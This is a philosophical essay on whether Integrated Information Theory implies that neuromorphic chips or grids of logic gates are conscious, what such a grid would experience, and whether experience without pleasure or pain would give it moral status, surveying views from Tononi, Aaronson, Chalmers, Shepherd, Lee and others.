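- **Lateral links.** Connections between neighbours in the same layer make it harder to find a cheap cut. They also give the chip the overlapping, grid-like pattern that proponents associate with large complexes.
- **Timing.** In a clocked chip, each stored bit keeps its value between ticks, whatever its neighbours do. At a very short time step, the bits are therefore almost independent, and the links between them appear only over a full clock cycle. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes chips without a central clock, in which each artificial neuron runs on its own continuous timeline and stays in constant causal contact with the rest.
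- **Memory.** Some neuromorphic designs store and process data in the same component, such as a memristor, whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. This removes the narrow channel between processor and memory.

Many chips sold or studied as neuromorphic lack some of these features. SpiNNaker, for example, has 57,600 nodes with 18 processors each, according to *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025). Its more than one million processors are general-purpose and simulate neurons in software. If proponents are right that ordinary computers break up into smaller systems, SpiNNaker should too.

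Intel's Loihi 2 is harder to classify. In a survey of such hardware, *IzhiRISC-V* (2025) reports that it supports up to a million neurons on 128 cores, or about 7,800 per core. This suggests that many neurons take turns using the same circuits, in which case the network is partly simulated. The survey also classes Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth as synchronous digital designs, so neuromorphic chips can have shared timing. Analog and mixed analog-digital chips are closer to what Tononi and Koch have in mind, but even with the right sort of neurons, such a chip could run a network with no feedback.

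Nobody appears to have published an estimate of φ_s or Φ for an existing neuromorphic chip. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues explicitly exclude neuromorphic computers from their discussion of machines. *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (2024) proposes training networks on such hardware to reach a high Φ, but describes the process as hypothetical. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues propose to build a mathematical model of a neuromorphic computer, have it simulate a small target system, and compare the model's cause-effect structure with the target's. They name BrainScaleS, a European neuromorphic system, as a practical platform for such simulations. They leave open whether the model would have almost no cause-effect structure, a rich one unrelated to the target's, or a rich one similar to the target's.

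The calculation would be very demanding, because a complete table for 117 two-state units has 2¹¹⁷ rows, or about 10³⁵. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues could take shortcuts with the conventional computer because its narrow channels made the weak points easy to find. A neuromorphic chip has no such channels, which makes it a better candidate but also makes its φ_s harder to compute. Quicker substitutes exist, but researchers have not systematically checked them against φ_s.

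### Crystals and rocks

The theory's proponents do not expect ordinary matter to qualify, although a crystal is also a regular lattice whose parts affect their neighbours, and it needs no engineering. Tononi and Koch (2015) deny that a heap of sand is conscious. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues say that there is nothing it is like to be a rock, which they regard as a collection of much smaller entities that hold together tightly. Barrett and colleagues picture space as filled with such tiny complexes, each with minimal experience at most, and with larger ones only where matter is arranged in a very complex way.

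There is some reason to expect a crystal to have a low φ_s, because its atoms jostle at random and noise sharply lowers the φ_s of large systems. But we can't use the theory to rule out a conscious crystal without doing the calculation, and a very cold, orderly crystal would be harder to rule out than a rock.

### When the present state is not enough

Real objects pose a more basic problem than the length of the calculation. In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues argued that the procedure for calculating φ_s and Φ does not always have a definite answer. It requires the probability of each next state given only the present state, but under some descriptions of a system, called non-Markovian, the next state also depends on what happened earlier.

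A device might step through three states in a fixed cycle: A, B, C, then A again. Described this way, it has no memory, because its present state determines the next one. A coarser description might count A and B as "off" and C as "on", so that the device repeats the sequence off, off, on. When the device is off, the probability that it will be on at the next step then depends on its previous state. If it was on a moment ago, it must be in state A, and the probability is 0. If it was off a moment ago, it must be in state B, and the probability is 1. IIT needs a table with a single value for this probability, but the coarser description gives two.

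One could treat both histories as equally likely and enter ½. This works for the three-state device, since looking further back gives the same answer. Barrett and colleagues report that it fails in other cases, such as a random walk, in which something moves left or right at random each step. A random walk never settles into a stable pattern, and the results may not settle either as one looks further back.

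One also cannot ignore the descriptions that have memory, because every grain needs a φ_s before anyone can say which has the highest. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a single grain with memory leaves the result undefined. This affects digital chips as well as brains. Engineers design a clocked chip so that its stored bits and inputs at one tick determine its stored bits at the next, which gives a neat table at that grain. But many coarser descriptions of the same chip have memory, just as "off" and "on" do in the example.

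Continuous quantities cause another difficulty. The procedure for calculating integrated information starts by treating all states as equally likely, which makes no sense for a voltage with no strict upper or lower limit. One can divide the voltage into discrete levels, but Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the results stay finite as the levels become finer. The theory's mathematics therefore fits clockless analog chips especially poorly, even though they look like the best candidates for a large complex.

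Barrett and colleagues suggest that the only solution may be to rewrite the procedure to use only the system's present configuration. They would also like a version that applies to continuous fields, such as the electromagnetic field, because fundamental physics describes the world in terms of fields. Either change could alter which devices qualify. A version based on fields might give different results for two chips with the same wiring but different physical layouts.

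### What anyone can say about a named device

Nobody has computed φ_s or Φ for any real physical system, so no one can cite a figure to show whether a particular laptop, Loihi 2 or the Rule 110 chip is conscious. If strong IIT is true, the best-supported expectation is that a conventional computer has no large, unified experience, because its design has easily identified one-way connections and narrow channels. Even this expectation comes from an idealised model and assumes that no overlooked grain would change the result.

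There is no comparable argument in either direction for a chip that physically wires thousands of gates into a grid. Engineers could build one with existing technology and would know every connection in it, but they could not say whether it was one complex or thousands. That depends on the chip's physical units and error rates, and on a procedure that is not yet well defined.

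## What would a conscious grid experience?

If someone built a grid of logic gates that formed a single complex, what we owed it might depend on what it experienced, since a system in pain has a stronger claim on us than one that feels neither good nor bad. According to IIT, the grid would experience empty space.

### The blank wall

Tononi defended this answer in his 2014 reply to Aaronson, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*. He argued that someone looking at a blank screen experiences much more than it seems. The viewer is aware, all at once and without calculating, of every location on the screen, which locations are to the left of or above others, and how far apart they are. Tononi concluded that something physical must specify these relationships through its causes and effects, and that a two-dimensional grid can do so whether its units are on or off. In a passage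 that Aaronson quotes, Tononi added that the grid does less to represent space for an observer than to create it from the grid's own perspective.

Aaronson objects that seeing a wall may feel like something even if being a wall does not. But Tononi's argument, at least in its later form, is about grids of neurons in the viewer's brain. In parts of the visual cortex, neurons connect mainly to their neighbours, and Tononi thinks these grids make the wall look extended. On his view, a grid of gates is conscious because it resembles these parts of the cortex. Aaronson's objection would be decisive if Tononi had instead inferred that the wall is conscious from the viewer's experience of it.

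The objection still points to a gap, because cortical grids might give human experience its spatial character only as parts of a brain that is conscious for other reasons. To conclude that a grid could experience something by itself, we also need IIT's claim that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, and staring at a wall provides no evidence for that claim.

### Spots and sets of units

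In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (2019), Haun and Tononi turned the argument into a calculation. They describe a visual expanse as made up of "spots" of every size, from a single point to the whole expanse. Each spot overlaps itself, and spots also stand in three relations to each other:

- **Inclusion.** A spot contains smaller spots, lies within larger ones, or both.
- **Connection.** Two spots can partly overlap, and the overlap is itself a spot.
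- **Fusion.** Two overlapping spots together make up a larger spot.

Haun and Tononi argue that these relations make space feel extended. They then look for the same pattern in a cause-effect structure, with distinctions in place of spots.

A simple grid might have four units in a row, A, B, C and D, each influencing itself and its immediate neighbours. In an idealised version of the calculation, a set of units contributes a distinction only if it forms an unbroken run, because dividing a run always cuts a link. The pair A and C doesn't contribute one, since the two units have no direct link and separating them loses nothing.

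| Size of set | Sets that count | Sets that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | none |
| 2 | AB, BC, CD | AC, AD, BD |
| 3 | ABC, BCD | ABD, ACD |
| 4 | ABCD | none |

The ten sets that count overlap in the same way as spots. ABC includes AB and BC. ABC and BCD are connected, because their overlap, BC, also counts. AB and BC fuse into ABC. The distance between AB and CD corresponds to the smallest set that covers both, ABCD.

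The sets that don't count help to put the units in order. B must lie between A and C because AB and BC count and AC does not, though nothing inside the system labels A as the leftmost unit. If only the single units and the whole row counted, the units would have no order. Haun and Tononi say that if only the whole row counted, the system could experience at most an undifferentiated "lump."

The full calculation is more complicated. Haun and Tononi analyzed a row of eight noisy units that were all off and found that 133 of the 255 possible sets of units contribute distinctions. There are 7,976 relations between pairs of these distinctions and more than 870,000 among groups of three. Since a row of eight contains only 36 unbroken runs, at least 97 of the distinctions come from sets with gaps. A set such as BD can probably contribute a distinction because B and D both act on C. Haun and Tononi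 compare the resulting shape to a long, flat ribbon, not a line.

Even so, 117 of the 133 distinctions fit the spatial pattern in at least one direction, by joining into larger ones or dividing into smaller ones. When Haun and Tononi scrambled the connections, the network had more distinctions (153), but none fully fitted the pattern. This control shows that the pattern comes from the grid-like layout and not merely from having many distinctions.

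They also cite evidence from human vision. People with extensive damage to the visual cortex on one side lose half of their visual field but typically don't notice, because the missing half doesn't look dark or empty to them. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly flashed two points at the same time to change the strength of the links between the corresponding places in the cortex. Afterwards, points at other, more widely spaced positions looked closer together. Both findings involve only grids in conscious brains, and they suggest that these grids shape how space looks to a person, which weak IIT could also accept.

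### Would XOR gates give the same result?

Haun and Tononi did not use XOR gates, calculate Φ, or check whether their row forms a complex. They say that other connection strengths and activation rules gave similar results, but XOR is an extreme case.

Three XOR gates in a row, each reading itself and its immediate neighbours, have fewer distinctions than the idealised row, in which A, B, C, AB, BC and ABC would all count. The single gates no longer count as distinctions. Every gate that reads B also reads at least one other gate, and a random value from that gate makes the output random, so B has no effect of its own. The same is true of A and C. AB can still count, because A and B together fix A's next value. But AB and BC overlap at B, which is no longer a distinction, so they are no longer connected.

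A larger grid might recover some of the spatial pattern. But in the interior of a two-dimensional XOR grid, a set of gates can have an effect only if it contains all the inputs of some gate, so it must contain at least four gates. Haun and Tononi's two-dimensional example is a grid of threshold units, and they examined only a sample of its distinctions. Even if IIT is true and a large XOR grid is conscious, it is still a conjecture that the grid would experience space.

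### The rope

Aaronson's preferred objection to the blank-wall argument is that the experience of looking at a rope also has a felt structure. Some points on the rope look further left than others, and some lie between two others. The points also have a single natural order, which those on a wall lack. Yet a line of gates has very little integrated information however long it is, so Aaronson takes IIT to imply that it is not conscious. He asks why the felt structure of a rope isn't a reason to think that a line is conscious, if the felt structure of a wall is a reason to think that a grid is.

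Haun and Tononi's main example is a one-dimensional row, and they find the spatial pattern there too. IIT sets no minimum φ_s for a complex to be conscious, so if a line of gates formed a complex, the theory would imply that it had some experience, presumably of extent in one dimension. A long line might instead break up into shorter complexes.

But this answer makes the blank-wall argument less useful. If walls and ropes both have the right felt structure, then we cannot tell by introspection whether a grid or a line is conscious. That depends on which sets of units are complexes, and we can determine this only by calculating φ_s.

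The spatial pattern may also not be unique to space. Periods of time include one another, overlap and join together, as regions of space do, so one could ask why a row of units would experience space and not time.

### Felt time

Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) argue in *Why does time feel the way it does?* that felt time has a direction. When we hear a melody, the last few notes are still present in our experience but seem to be slipping towards the past. Comolatti and colleagues call the parts of this experience "moments" and model them with a row of seven units, A to G. Each unit acts strongly on its neighbour on one side (weight 0.6) and weakly on its neighbour on the other (0.1).

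In this row, 79 of the 127 possible sets contribute distinctions, and their causes and effects are shifted in opposite directions. For example, the set CDEF has its cause in DEF and its effect in CDE. In Haun and Tononi's symmetrical row, the cause and effect of a distinction usually fall on exactly the same units. According to Comolatti and colleagues, this contrast explains why flow differs from extent.

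On this account, felt time does not require anything to change. Comolatti and colleagues hold that a single state of the row, lasting about 30 milliseconds, specifies the whole felt present, including the notes that have just gone by. If the row formed a complex, or belonged to one, and stayed in that state for an hour, it would presumably experience time as flowing throughout.

A plain grid would not experience time as flowing, because each gate affects its neighbours equally in every direction. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, another statement of integrated information theory, similarly describes an empty canvas as feeling extended instead of flowing in time.

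The account of time is more tentative than the account of space. Comolatti and colleagues say that nobody knows which brain regions support the experience of time, and they assume that their row belongs to a larger complex. They also match moments only to distinctions that come from unbroken runs, nearly a third of the total. This is awkward because the theory holds that every part of the structure corresponds to something in the experience.

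### Idle grids and unpowered grids

All eight units in Haun and Tononi's row are off but not disabled, so the row still has a cause-effect structure. For example, when units C and D are off, the probability that both will be off at the next step is 0.996, and it would be far lower if they were on.

Now suppose that B, in the row of four, is stuck off whatever its inputs. The six sets that contain B disappear, leaving only A, C, D and CD, with A cut off from the rest. If B was already off, the row's current state has not changed, but the row can no longer be a single complex.

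Haun and Tononi similarly predict that a visual cortex whose neurons are silent but able to fire would support an experience of empty space. They also predict that blocking the links between neighbouring neurons would make felt space vanish, even if the neurons kept firing. In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi describe a network that lacks these links but represents and responds to locations as a grid does. They argue that this network cannot account for felt space.

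The same distinction applies to a grid of gates:

- **Powered and idle.** Every gate is at 0, but changing one would still change its neighbours. The grid keeps its full cause-effect structure, and so its experience.
- **Without power.** Every gate may still read 0, but changing an input no longer changes any output. All the gates are disabled, so the grid as a whole has no experience. At most, the matter in the chip would form the kind of tiny complexes that proponents expect in a rock.
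- **Powered, with the clock stopped.** If the clock lies outside the complex, IIT treats it as fixed, so the stored bits cannot affect each other and the experience apparently ends.

In all three cases, all the gates are at zero. If IIT is right, someone could end the grid's experience by stopping a clock, without changing the state of any gate.

### Is an idle grid only minimally conscious?

On Φ alone, a big enough grid would seem to be more conscious than any human being. Barrett and colleagues, who would replace that single figure with several, suggest three quantities:

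1. the average Φ over a period of time, as a measure of intensity;
2. how much the cause-effect structure varies over that period;
3. how complex the structure is, where complexity comes from differences in how the parts are connected.

An idle grid would score highly only on the first. Its structure never varies, and its connections are the same everywhere. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is minimally conscious, however large it is. They admit that even minimal consciousness in a grid may seem counterintuitive, but consider this a much smaller problem for the theory than unlimited consciousness.

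The reply works best for an idle grid. An XOR grid that starts with a mixture of 0s and 1s may keep changing for a very long time. When Haun and Tononi switched on four of the eight units in their row, the structure changed but remained broadly spatial. They compare the result to a region standing out from the rest of the visual field. An active grid might therefore experience something like a flickering pattern, and its score for variation would no longer be zero. The grid would still do nothing intelligent, so a slightly weaker version of the original puzzle would remain.

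The third quantity, complexity, also needs a definition. Barrett and colleagues say that an idle grid's complexity would be minimal by any measure, but a measure that counted relations would give a large grid an enormous score. Their conclusion holds for measures of variety, which they seem to have in mind.

They go further and claim that an idle grid would have an experience when it was first assembled but no further experiences while it remained idle. This is hard to reconcile with IIT, which by their own summary calculates a system's consciousness from its current state and causal mechanisms. An idle grid's state and mechanisms don't change, so its φ_s, Φ and cause-effect structure must also stay the same. The formulas contain no term for whether a state is new. Albantakis and colleagues also deny that change is essential to experience.

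Barrett and colleagues' first measure supports the same conclusion. They say that the grid's average Φ would be large, but it would fall towards zero over time if the grid's experience ended after the first step.

A more plausible version of their claim is that the grid's experience would never change. This could be a single experience that lasts as long as the power stays on, or a long series of identical ones. IIT's formulas do not seem to favour either description, but the grid is conscious the whole time on both. Anyone who thinks its experience matters morally therefore can't dismiss it as a brief event that ended years ago.

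### Would the experience be rich?

Haun and Tononi write of the "extraordinary richness" of spatial experience, meaning its vast number of distinctions and relations. A larger grid would have more of both, but of the same kind, so its experience would be like looking at a larger blank wall.

The grid would probably experience even less than that comparison suggests. A person who stares at a wall sees its colour, feels their own body, thinks about other things and soon gets bored. Haun and Tononi acknowledge that we can't strip all this away and experience space alone. They have not yet explained how we experience depth, or the feeling of being at the centre of a scene. They suggest that experiencing objects depends on units arranged in a hierarchy, and that experiencing colour may depend on small clusters of units at each location, but a plain grid has neither the hierarchy nor the clusters.

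A uniform grid also has no obvious source of a self or desires, though IIT requires neither for experience. Nothing in the grid appears to represent the grid to itself or to make one of its states better for it than another.

Pain is harder to rule out. IIT implies that pain, like space, must correspond to some kind of cause-effect structure, but its proponents have not said which kind. Barrett and colleagues doubt that the theory could capture the capacity for suffering. The best argument that a grid feels no pain is that its entire structure corresponds to spatial extent and, according to IIT, an experience contains nothing beyond that structure. This argument is weaker because 16 of the 133 distinctions in Haun and Tononi's row do not fit the spatial pattern, and for XOR gates the pattern itself is uncertain.

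The experience IIT attributes to a plain grid is better described as "vast and uniform" than as "rich," which suggests variety or something to enjoy. The theory gives no reason to expect either. If the spatial account is correct, the grid experiences an empty expanse and has no feelings about the emptiness.

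## Would experience without pleasure or pain give a system moral status?

If IIT is right and a large grid of gates experiences only an empty expanse, does it matter morally what happens to the grid? Readers of Aaronson's blog raised the moral question shortly after he published Tononi's reply in 2014. One commenter, Sid K, suggested using ethics to test claims about consciousness: if we think something is conscious, we should usually be unhappy to see it destroyed. Sid K then asked whether Tononi would rather see a grid of XOR gates destroyed or a living human cerebellum. Tononi had used the cerebellum as an example of brain tissue that contributes almost nothing to consciousness, although it has more than four times as many neurons as the cortex.

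Another reader, Will, answered that a grid that can experience space might still not feel pain, whereas destroying someone's cerebellum would presumably make that person suffer. He quoted Jeremy Bentham's question about animals, "Can they suffer?", and said that the conscious grid is a problem only for people who believe it is wrong to destroy consciousness.

Will's answer exposes a flaw in the test. A living human cerebellum belongs to a person who needs it, so anyone would save it for that person's sake. A fairer choice would be between a grid and an unneeded cerebellum in a dish, where it is much less obvious which to save.

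Sid K replied that we normally expect a conscious being to have intentions, to respond to us and to arouse our empathy. If the grid does none of this, and its experience makes no difference to how we should treat it, Sid K asked what calling it conscious adds. Will thought that this confused whether something is conscious with whether we feel moral concern for it. A person whose only experience is of staring at featureless walls is conscious, but we might or might not feel any moral concern for them. Philosophers have since argued about several closely similar cases.

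### Narrow sentientism and the Vulcans

Will's first answer is a version of narrow sentientism. The philosopher Peter Singer holds this view and argues that a being that cannot suffer or enjoy anything has no interests for us to take into account.

Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, gives two reasons for the view. The first is that pain and pleasure are good or bad because of how they feel, so we need no further theory to explain why they matter. The second is that they give a being interests. Many philosophers accept that whatever is good for someone must connect with something they would find attractive or compelling, at least if they were rational and aware. An experience of empty space feels neither good nor bad, and the grid finds nothing attractive, so on this view the grid has no moral status.

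David Chalmers thinks narrow sentientism excludes too much. In *Reality+* (2022), he imagines "philosophical Vulcans", named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any other positive or negative emotion. They still see, hear and think, and may want to advance science, help other people or raise a family. Narrow sentientism implies that they have no moral status, but Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, and wrong to kill a planet of them to save one ordinary human. He concludes that moral status depends on consciousness rather than the capacity to suffer.

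Some narrow sentientists accept that a conscious being without pleasure or pain would have no moral status. David DeGrazia imagines angels who do what is right because it is right but feel nothing when they succeed or fail, and he doubts that they have anything at stake. Shepherd can see a Vulcan as a sophisticated computer that nobody need worry about turning off, but he also finds it hard to deny that its mental life has value.

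Even if Chalmers is right about Vulcans, it doesn't follow that the grid has moral status. A Vulcan has thoughts, goals, values and projects, and usually a wish to go on living. Any of these might help explain why killing it is wrong, and the grid has none of them.

Chalmers also describes a more extreme Vulcan that doesn't care whether it lives or dies, and says that killing it would be monstrous too. But to get from this Vulcan to the grid, we would also have to remove its other goals, thoughts, memories and senses, until only an awareness of empty space remained. Chalmers defends the Vulcan partly by pointing to its "rich conscious life", and little of that would be left. Someone could therefore be certain that the Vulcan has moral status without having an opinion about whether the grid does.

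Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* defines wide sentientism as the view that some experiences without valence matter morally. The Vulcan case is good evidence for that view, but the grid has moral status only if a stronger version is true, on which phenomenal consciousness of any kind is enough.

### Is any experience enough?

Chalmers holds that experience gives a system moral status even without pleasure or pain. He writes that if an entity can experience something, we should take that into account, although a minimally conscious system may have only minimal moral status. His reason is that consciousness is the ground of all value, meaning that nothing can be good or bad for a being except because of its consciousness.

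He supports this with a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, which are near-duplicates of human beings with no experience. Most people he has polled would kill the zombies. This suggests that consciousness is relevant to moral status and perhaps necessary for it, but it doesn't show that consciousness is sufficient, because the human also has everything else that a human life contains.

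A better test for the grid would compare two things that differ only in whether they are conscious, where the conscious one has almost nothing besides consciousness. The philosopher Andrew Lee proposed such a case in 2019, and Shepherd discusses it. The case involves two worlds, each containing only one creature. One creature experiences only slight brightness, and the other is not conscious. Lee and Shepherd both judge that neither world contains anything valuable for its own sake.

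IIT provides a similar pair of cases. It implies that an idle grid is conscious while its clock is running, and that an otherwise identical grid whose clock has stopped apparently isn't. According to wide sentientism, only the first has moral status. Many people will find this hard to believe, but some may do so only because they doubt that either grid is conscious. The brightness case avoids that problem because the creature is conscious by stipulation.

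A wide sentientist could reply that the grid's experience contains vastly more than a slight brightness, and that experience begins to matter once it is rich enough. Shepherd asks why adding more worthless experiences should ever produce something valuable. He imagines lab-grown brain tissue that forms something like a visual cortex and receives light through simple eye-like cups. This mind experiences a stream of vivid and varied images, but does nothing with them and wants nothing. In his view, it has no more interests than a plant. The grid is an even weaker candidate for moral status, because it resembles a piece of visual cortex but experiences no varied images.

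The argument about the heap is not conclusive. A melody may be valuable even if its individual notes are worthless, so the way experiences fit together might matter. But the grid's experience repeats the same few spatial relations, which makes it more like a single held note than a melody.

Shepherd thinks wide sentientists' best option is to appeal to acquaintance, the direct contact that consciousness gives us with whatever we experience. If what we are in contact with is valuable, the contact may be valuable too. Most neutral experiences, such as feeling a slight breeze on one's arm, don't meet this condition, but he allows a few exceptions, including the sense of selflessness that some people reach in intense meditation.

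That exception provides the most promising argument for the grid's moral status, because proponents of IIT have compared the experience of an inactive system to the "pure presence" that meditators describe. If the meditator's state is valuable because it brings release from worry or from an ordinary sense of self, the grid's experience lacks that value, since the grid never had either. But someone who thinks that bare presence is valuable in itself has a reason to value the grid's experience too.

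### Structure and sophistication

In his earlier book *Consciousness and Moral Status* (2018), Joshua Shepherd gives structure a different role. He argues that the value of an experience depends on its affect (its emotional character), its valence and its complex overall shape, and that this value partly explains how much moral status a being has.

As Levy (2024) describes the theory in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, most of our experiences are "thick", meaning that they unify many properties. A thick experience is valuable only if some of those properties are both evaluative and affective. When a composer and a small child listen to the same piece by Debussy, the composer has the richer experience because she grasps its harmonies and its place in musical history. The child may get a purer and more intense experience from playing.

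According to IIT, the grid's experience is unified and has an enormous amount of structure. But it contains no evaluation or affect, so on Shepherd's theory it has no value, and adding more gates would not give it any.

Levy points out that the composer's advantage comes from training, and that the capacities she has trained are at least partly functional, meaning we can describe them by what they do. Perhaps those capacities matter and consciousness adds little. Shepherd has since moved in this direction. In his 2024 paper, he is tempted by the view that a being deserves moral consideration if it knows what is valuable and can plan accordingly, even without experiences. On this view, an unconscious robot that cared for its friends and pursued knowledge would have a much better claim to moral consideration than a conscious grid.

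Much of this literature concerns whether consciousness is necessary for moral status, but the relevant question for the grid is whether it is sufficient. Shepherd's *Non-human moral status* argues that the case for necessity is too weak to guide policy. It also sorts the possible positions into six families, three of which imply that a simple conscious being has some moral status.

### Interests and welfare

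Luke Roelofs offers a view between narrow and wide sentientism, which Shepherd sets out as an argument:

1. A being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests.
2. A being's interests must be able to motivate it.
3. The kind of motivation involved in having interests requires phenomenal consciousness.
4. Therefore, a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it.

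Vulcans qualify because their conscious judgments about what is valuable move them to act, whereas the grid's experience of space doesn't move it to do anything. Jonathan Birch reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He suggests that a Vulcan has interests because it can reflect on its goals and endorse them, and that consciousness adds to its moral status because it experiences the success or failure of those goals. The grid has no goals, so it can't experience their success or failure.

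Shepherd objects to the third premise by asking why the motivation must be conscious, since an unconscious Vulcan could have the same goals and pursue them just as hard. This is a good objection to Roelofs, but it doesn't support giving the grid moral status, because the grid has no motivation, conscious or unconscious.

A more direct argument for the grid's moral status is based on the welfare of conscious beings. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) separates two questions that philosophers often conflate: what makes someone's life go better or worse, and what makes something a welfare subject, something whose life can go well or badly at all. He argues that being a welfare subject just is being conscious. He also assumes, as he says nearly everyone does, that every welfare subject has moral status.

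Lee considers a being called Zero, whose only possible experiences are of grey. These experiences are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and Zero has no desires or knowledge. Apart from the colour, Zero is almost exactly like the grid. Lee argues that Zero is a welfare subject whose welfare level is always 0, which is different from having no welfare level. Similarly, a photon has an electric charge of 0, whereas the number three has no charge at all.

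The difference would affect average welfare. If ten people each have a welfare of 10, their average is 10. Adding ten stones doesn't change this, because stones have no welfare to include. Adding ten Zeros cuts the average to 5, although the total is still 100.

Lee gives several reasons for counting Zero as a welfare subject. Zero's life seems worse than a life in paradise and better than a life in hell, which is hard to make sense of if it has no welfare level. Happy, a being that can only ever feel one pleasure, is clearly a welfare subject even though it can't become better or worse off, so the same limitation doesn't rule out Zero. Balanced, who always feels a pleasure and a pain that cancel out, is also a welfare subject, so having a welfare level that is always 0 doesn't rule out Zero either. Finally, we can arrange beings in a line from great pleasure, through milder and milder pleasure,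 to Zero, and then to greater and greater pain. If Zero is not a welfare subject, the line has a single gap in the middle.

However, Happy and Balanced both have feelings that are good or bad for them, and the dispute is about a being that has none. The photon example shows that 0 can be a genuine value, but not that Zero's welfare has that value. The line of cases is more persuasive, since it seems odd that the faintest pleasure could make something a welfare subject. But a narrow sentientist can reply that a being stops being a welfare subject when it loses the last thing that made its life good or bad. Lee himself says it is not obvious whether Zero is a welfare subject, and he would let the theory that does best on clearer cases decide.

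If Lee is right, the grid has moral status even though nothing could benefit or harm it while its experience had to stay neutral. Lee also doubts that consciousness in itself is good for a being. If it isn't, switching the grid off would not deprive it of anything good. Anyone who wronged the grid would have to do so without making it worse off, perhaps by failing to respect it.

### Doubts about phenomenal consciousness

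Diane O'Leary holds that bare consciousness earns respect. Levy reports that she thinks doctors would owe a conscious human being with no other mental states the same respect as any other patient. She reasons partly that each person's stream of experience is private and irreplaceable. If the same reasoning applied to machines, a conscious grid would have a very strong claim to respect.

Levy replies that thoughts available for reasoning and action are just as private and irreplaceable, whether or not they feel like anything. He also objects that the view would make mice inviolable, since they are almost certainly conscious. We could not then trap a few of them to protect grain that many people needed. Conscious grids would make this problem worse, because a factory could make thousands of inviolable beings.

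In Levy's own view, moral value depends mostly on functional properties. He allows that phenomenal consciousness may be enough for some moral value, but thinks it may add relatively little. The grid has no plans, beliefs or self-awareness, so it could have at most that small amount. One objection is that pain seems bad because of how it feels. Levy largely agrees, but this is no reason to give moral status to a grid that feels no pain.

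François Kammerer goes further in *Ethics without sentience*. He argues that if the mind is wholly material, phenomenal consciousness either doesn't exist or is quite different from how it seems when we look inward. In his view, we believe it has special moral significance largely because of how it seems, so we should doubt that belief. He extends the argument to all phenomenal states, including neutral ones. If he is right, even proof that the grid was conscious would not show that it had a special moral status.

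Kammerer also argues that it is often indeterminate whether a creature is conscious, because nothing settles how similar its brain processes must be to ours. This argument has little force if IIT is true, since the theory gives an exact rule for which systems are conscious. His argument about introspection also conflicts with IIT, which takes its axioms from experience as it seems to us. People who trust those axioms, and so accept that the grid is conscious, therefore have a reason to resist that argument.

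Dung replies to Kammerer that materialism gives us no reason to distrust introspection about whether consciousness matters. He lists three kinds of support for thinking that it does, but none of them extends easily to the grid:

- **Introspection.** Pain strikes us as bad when we attend to it. An empty stretch of the visual field doesn't strike us as good or bad.
- **Theory.** A being in pain has an interest in the pain stopping. An experience of empty space creates no comparable interest.
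- **Cases.** Conscious pain seems far worse than unconscious pain processing. A conscious experience of slight brightness doesn't seem clearly better or worse than no experience.

Someone could reject Kammerer's scepticism entirely and still have no positive reason to think that the grid matters.

### "It exists for itself"

IIT's axiom of intrinsicality may seem to offer a reason to think that experience without pleasure or pain gives a system moral status. According to the axiom, every experience exists for itself, which sounds close to the definition of moral status as mattering for one's own sake.

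But the two phrases mean different things. In IIT, "for itself" means only that the experience doesn't depend on an outside observer. We can't infer from this whether the experience's existence is good, or whether anything is good for it. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), a statement of the theory, holds that an experience feels as it does because of what it is in itself, not its relation to something else. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) adds that the way an experience feels is also what it means. But an experience can have this kind of meaning and still be worthless.

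IIT's axioms and postulates include no claims about value, so an argument from intrinsic existence to moral status needs a further premise, such as that whatever exists for itself has a good of its own. Lee suggests something related when he says that consciousness concerns how things feel for a subject and welfare concerns how good things are for a subject. He calls the connection speculative, and it better supports the claim that only conscious beings have welfare than the claim that all conscious beings do. It is unclear whether any proponent of IIT has argued from intrinsic existence to moral value.

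### What if the grid is not neutral?

So far we have assumed that the grid feels neither pleasure nor pain. Proponents of IIT cannot yet confirm this, because they have no agreed account of valence. Albantakis and colleagues hold that every property of an experience matches a property of its cause-effect structure. If they are right, some feature of the structure must make an experience painful, but nobody knows which.

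A small change in wiring might be enough to produce a pleasant or painful experience. In the model of Comolatti and colleagues, lopsided connections are supposed to be enough to turn an experience of extent into one of flowing time. The theory doesn't rule out that some other simple pattern of connections could feel like pain. The state of the gates might matter too, since a cause-effect structure depends on the system's current state as well as its wiring. A grid that felt nothing unpleasant while idle might be capable of pain in another state. That capacity would matter under narrow sentientism, which is about what a being can feel.

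Johnson (2016), in *Principia Qualia*, proposes that the pleasantness of an experience depends on the symmetry of the mathematical structure that represents it. If so, a uniform grid's experience might be pleasant, because the grid is highly symmetrical. This is very speculative, and proponents of IIT have not adopted it, but it shows that whether the grid's experience is neutral depends on something IIT lacks, an account of what makes experience pleasant or unpleasant.

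If a simple circuit could feel pain, narrow and wide sentientists would agree that it mattered, even if it had no goals and could do nothing to avoid the pain. Its moral status would therefore no longer depend on the dispute about Vulcans. We also couldn't detect the pain from the circuit's behaviour, because it could not flinch, cry out or learn to avoid anything. The table compares the verdicts on a neutral grid with those on a grid that feels pain.

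| Position | What gives a being moral status | Grid that experiences only empty space | Grid that feels pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow sentientism (Singer, DeGrazia) | The capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience | No | Yes |
| Wide sentientism (Chalmers) | Phenomenal consciousness of any kind | Yes, but perhaps minimal | Yes |
| Affect and structure (Shepherd, 2018) | Experience with affective value, shaped by its structure | No | Yes, to some degree |
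| Knowledge of value (Shepherd, 2024) | Knowing what is valuable and planning accordingly, with or without consciousness | No | Not on this basis, though the pain might count separately |
| Motivational sentientism (Roelofs) | Conscious states that can motivate | No | Only if the pain can motivate it |
| Welfare subjects (Lee) | Having a welfare level, which every conscious being does | Yes, with welfare fixed at 0 | Yes, with welfare that can fall below 0 |
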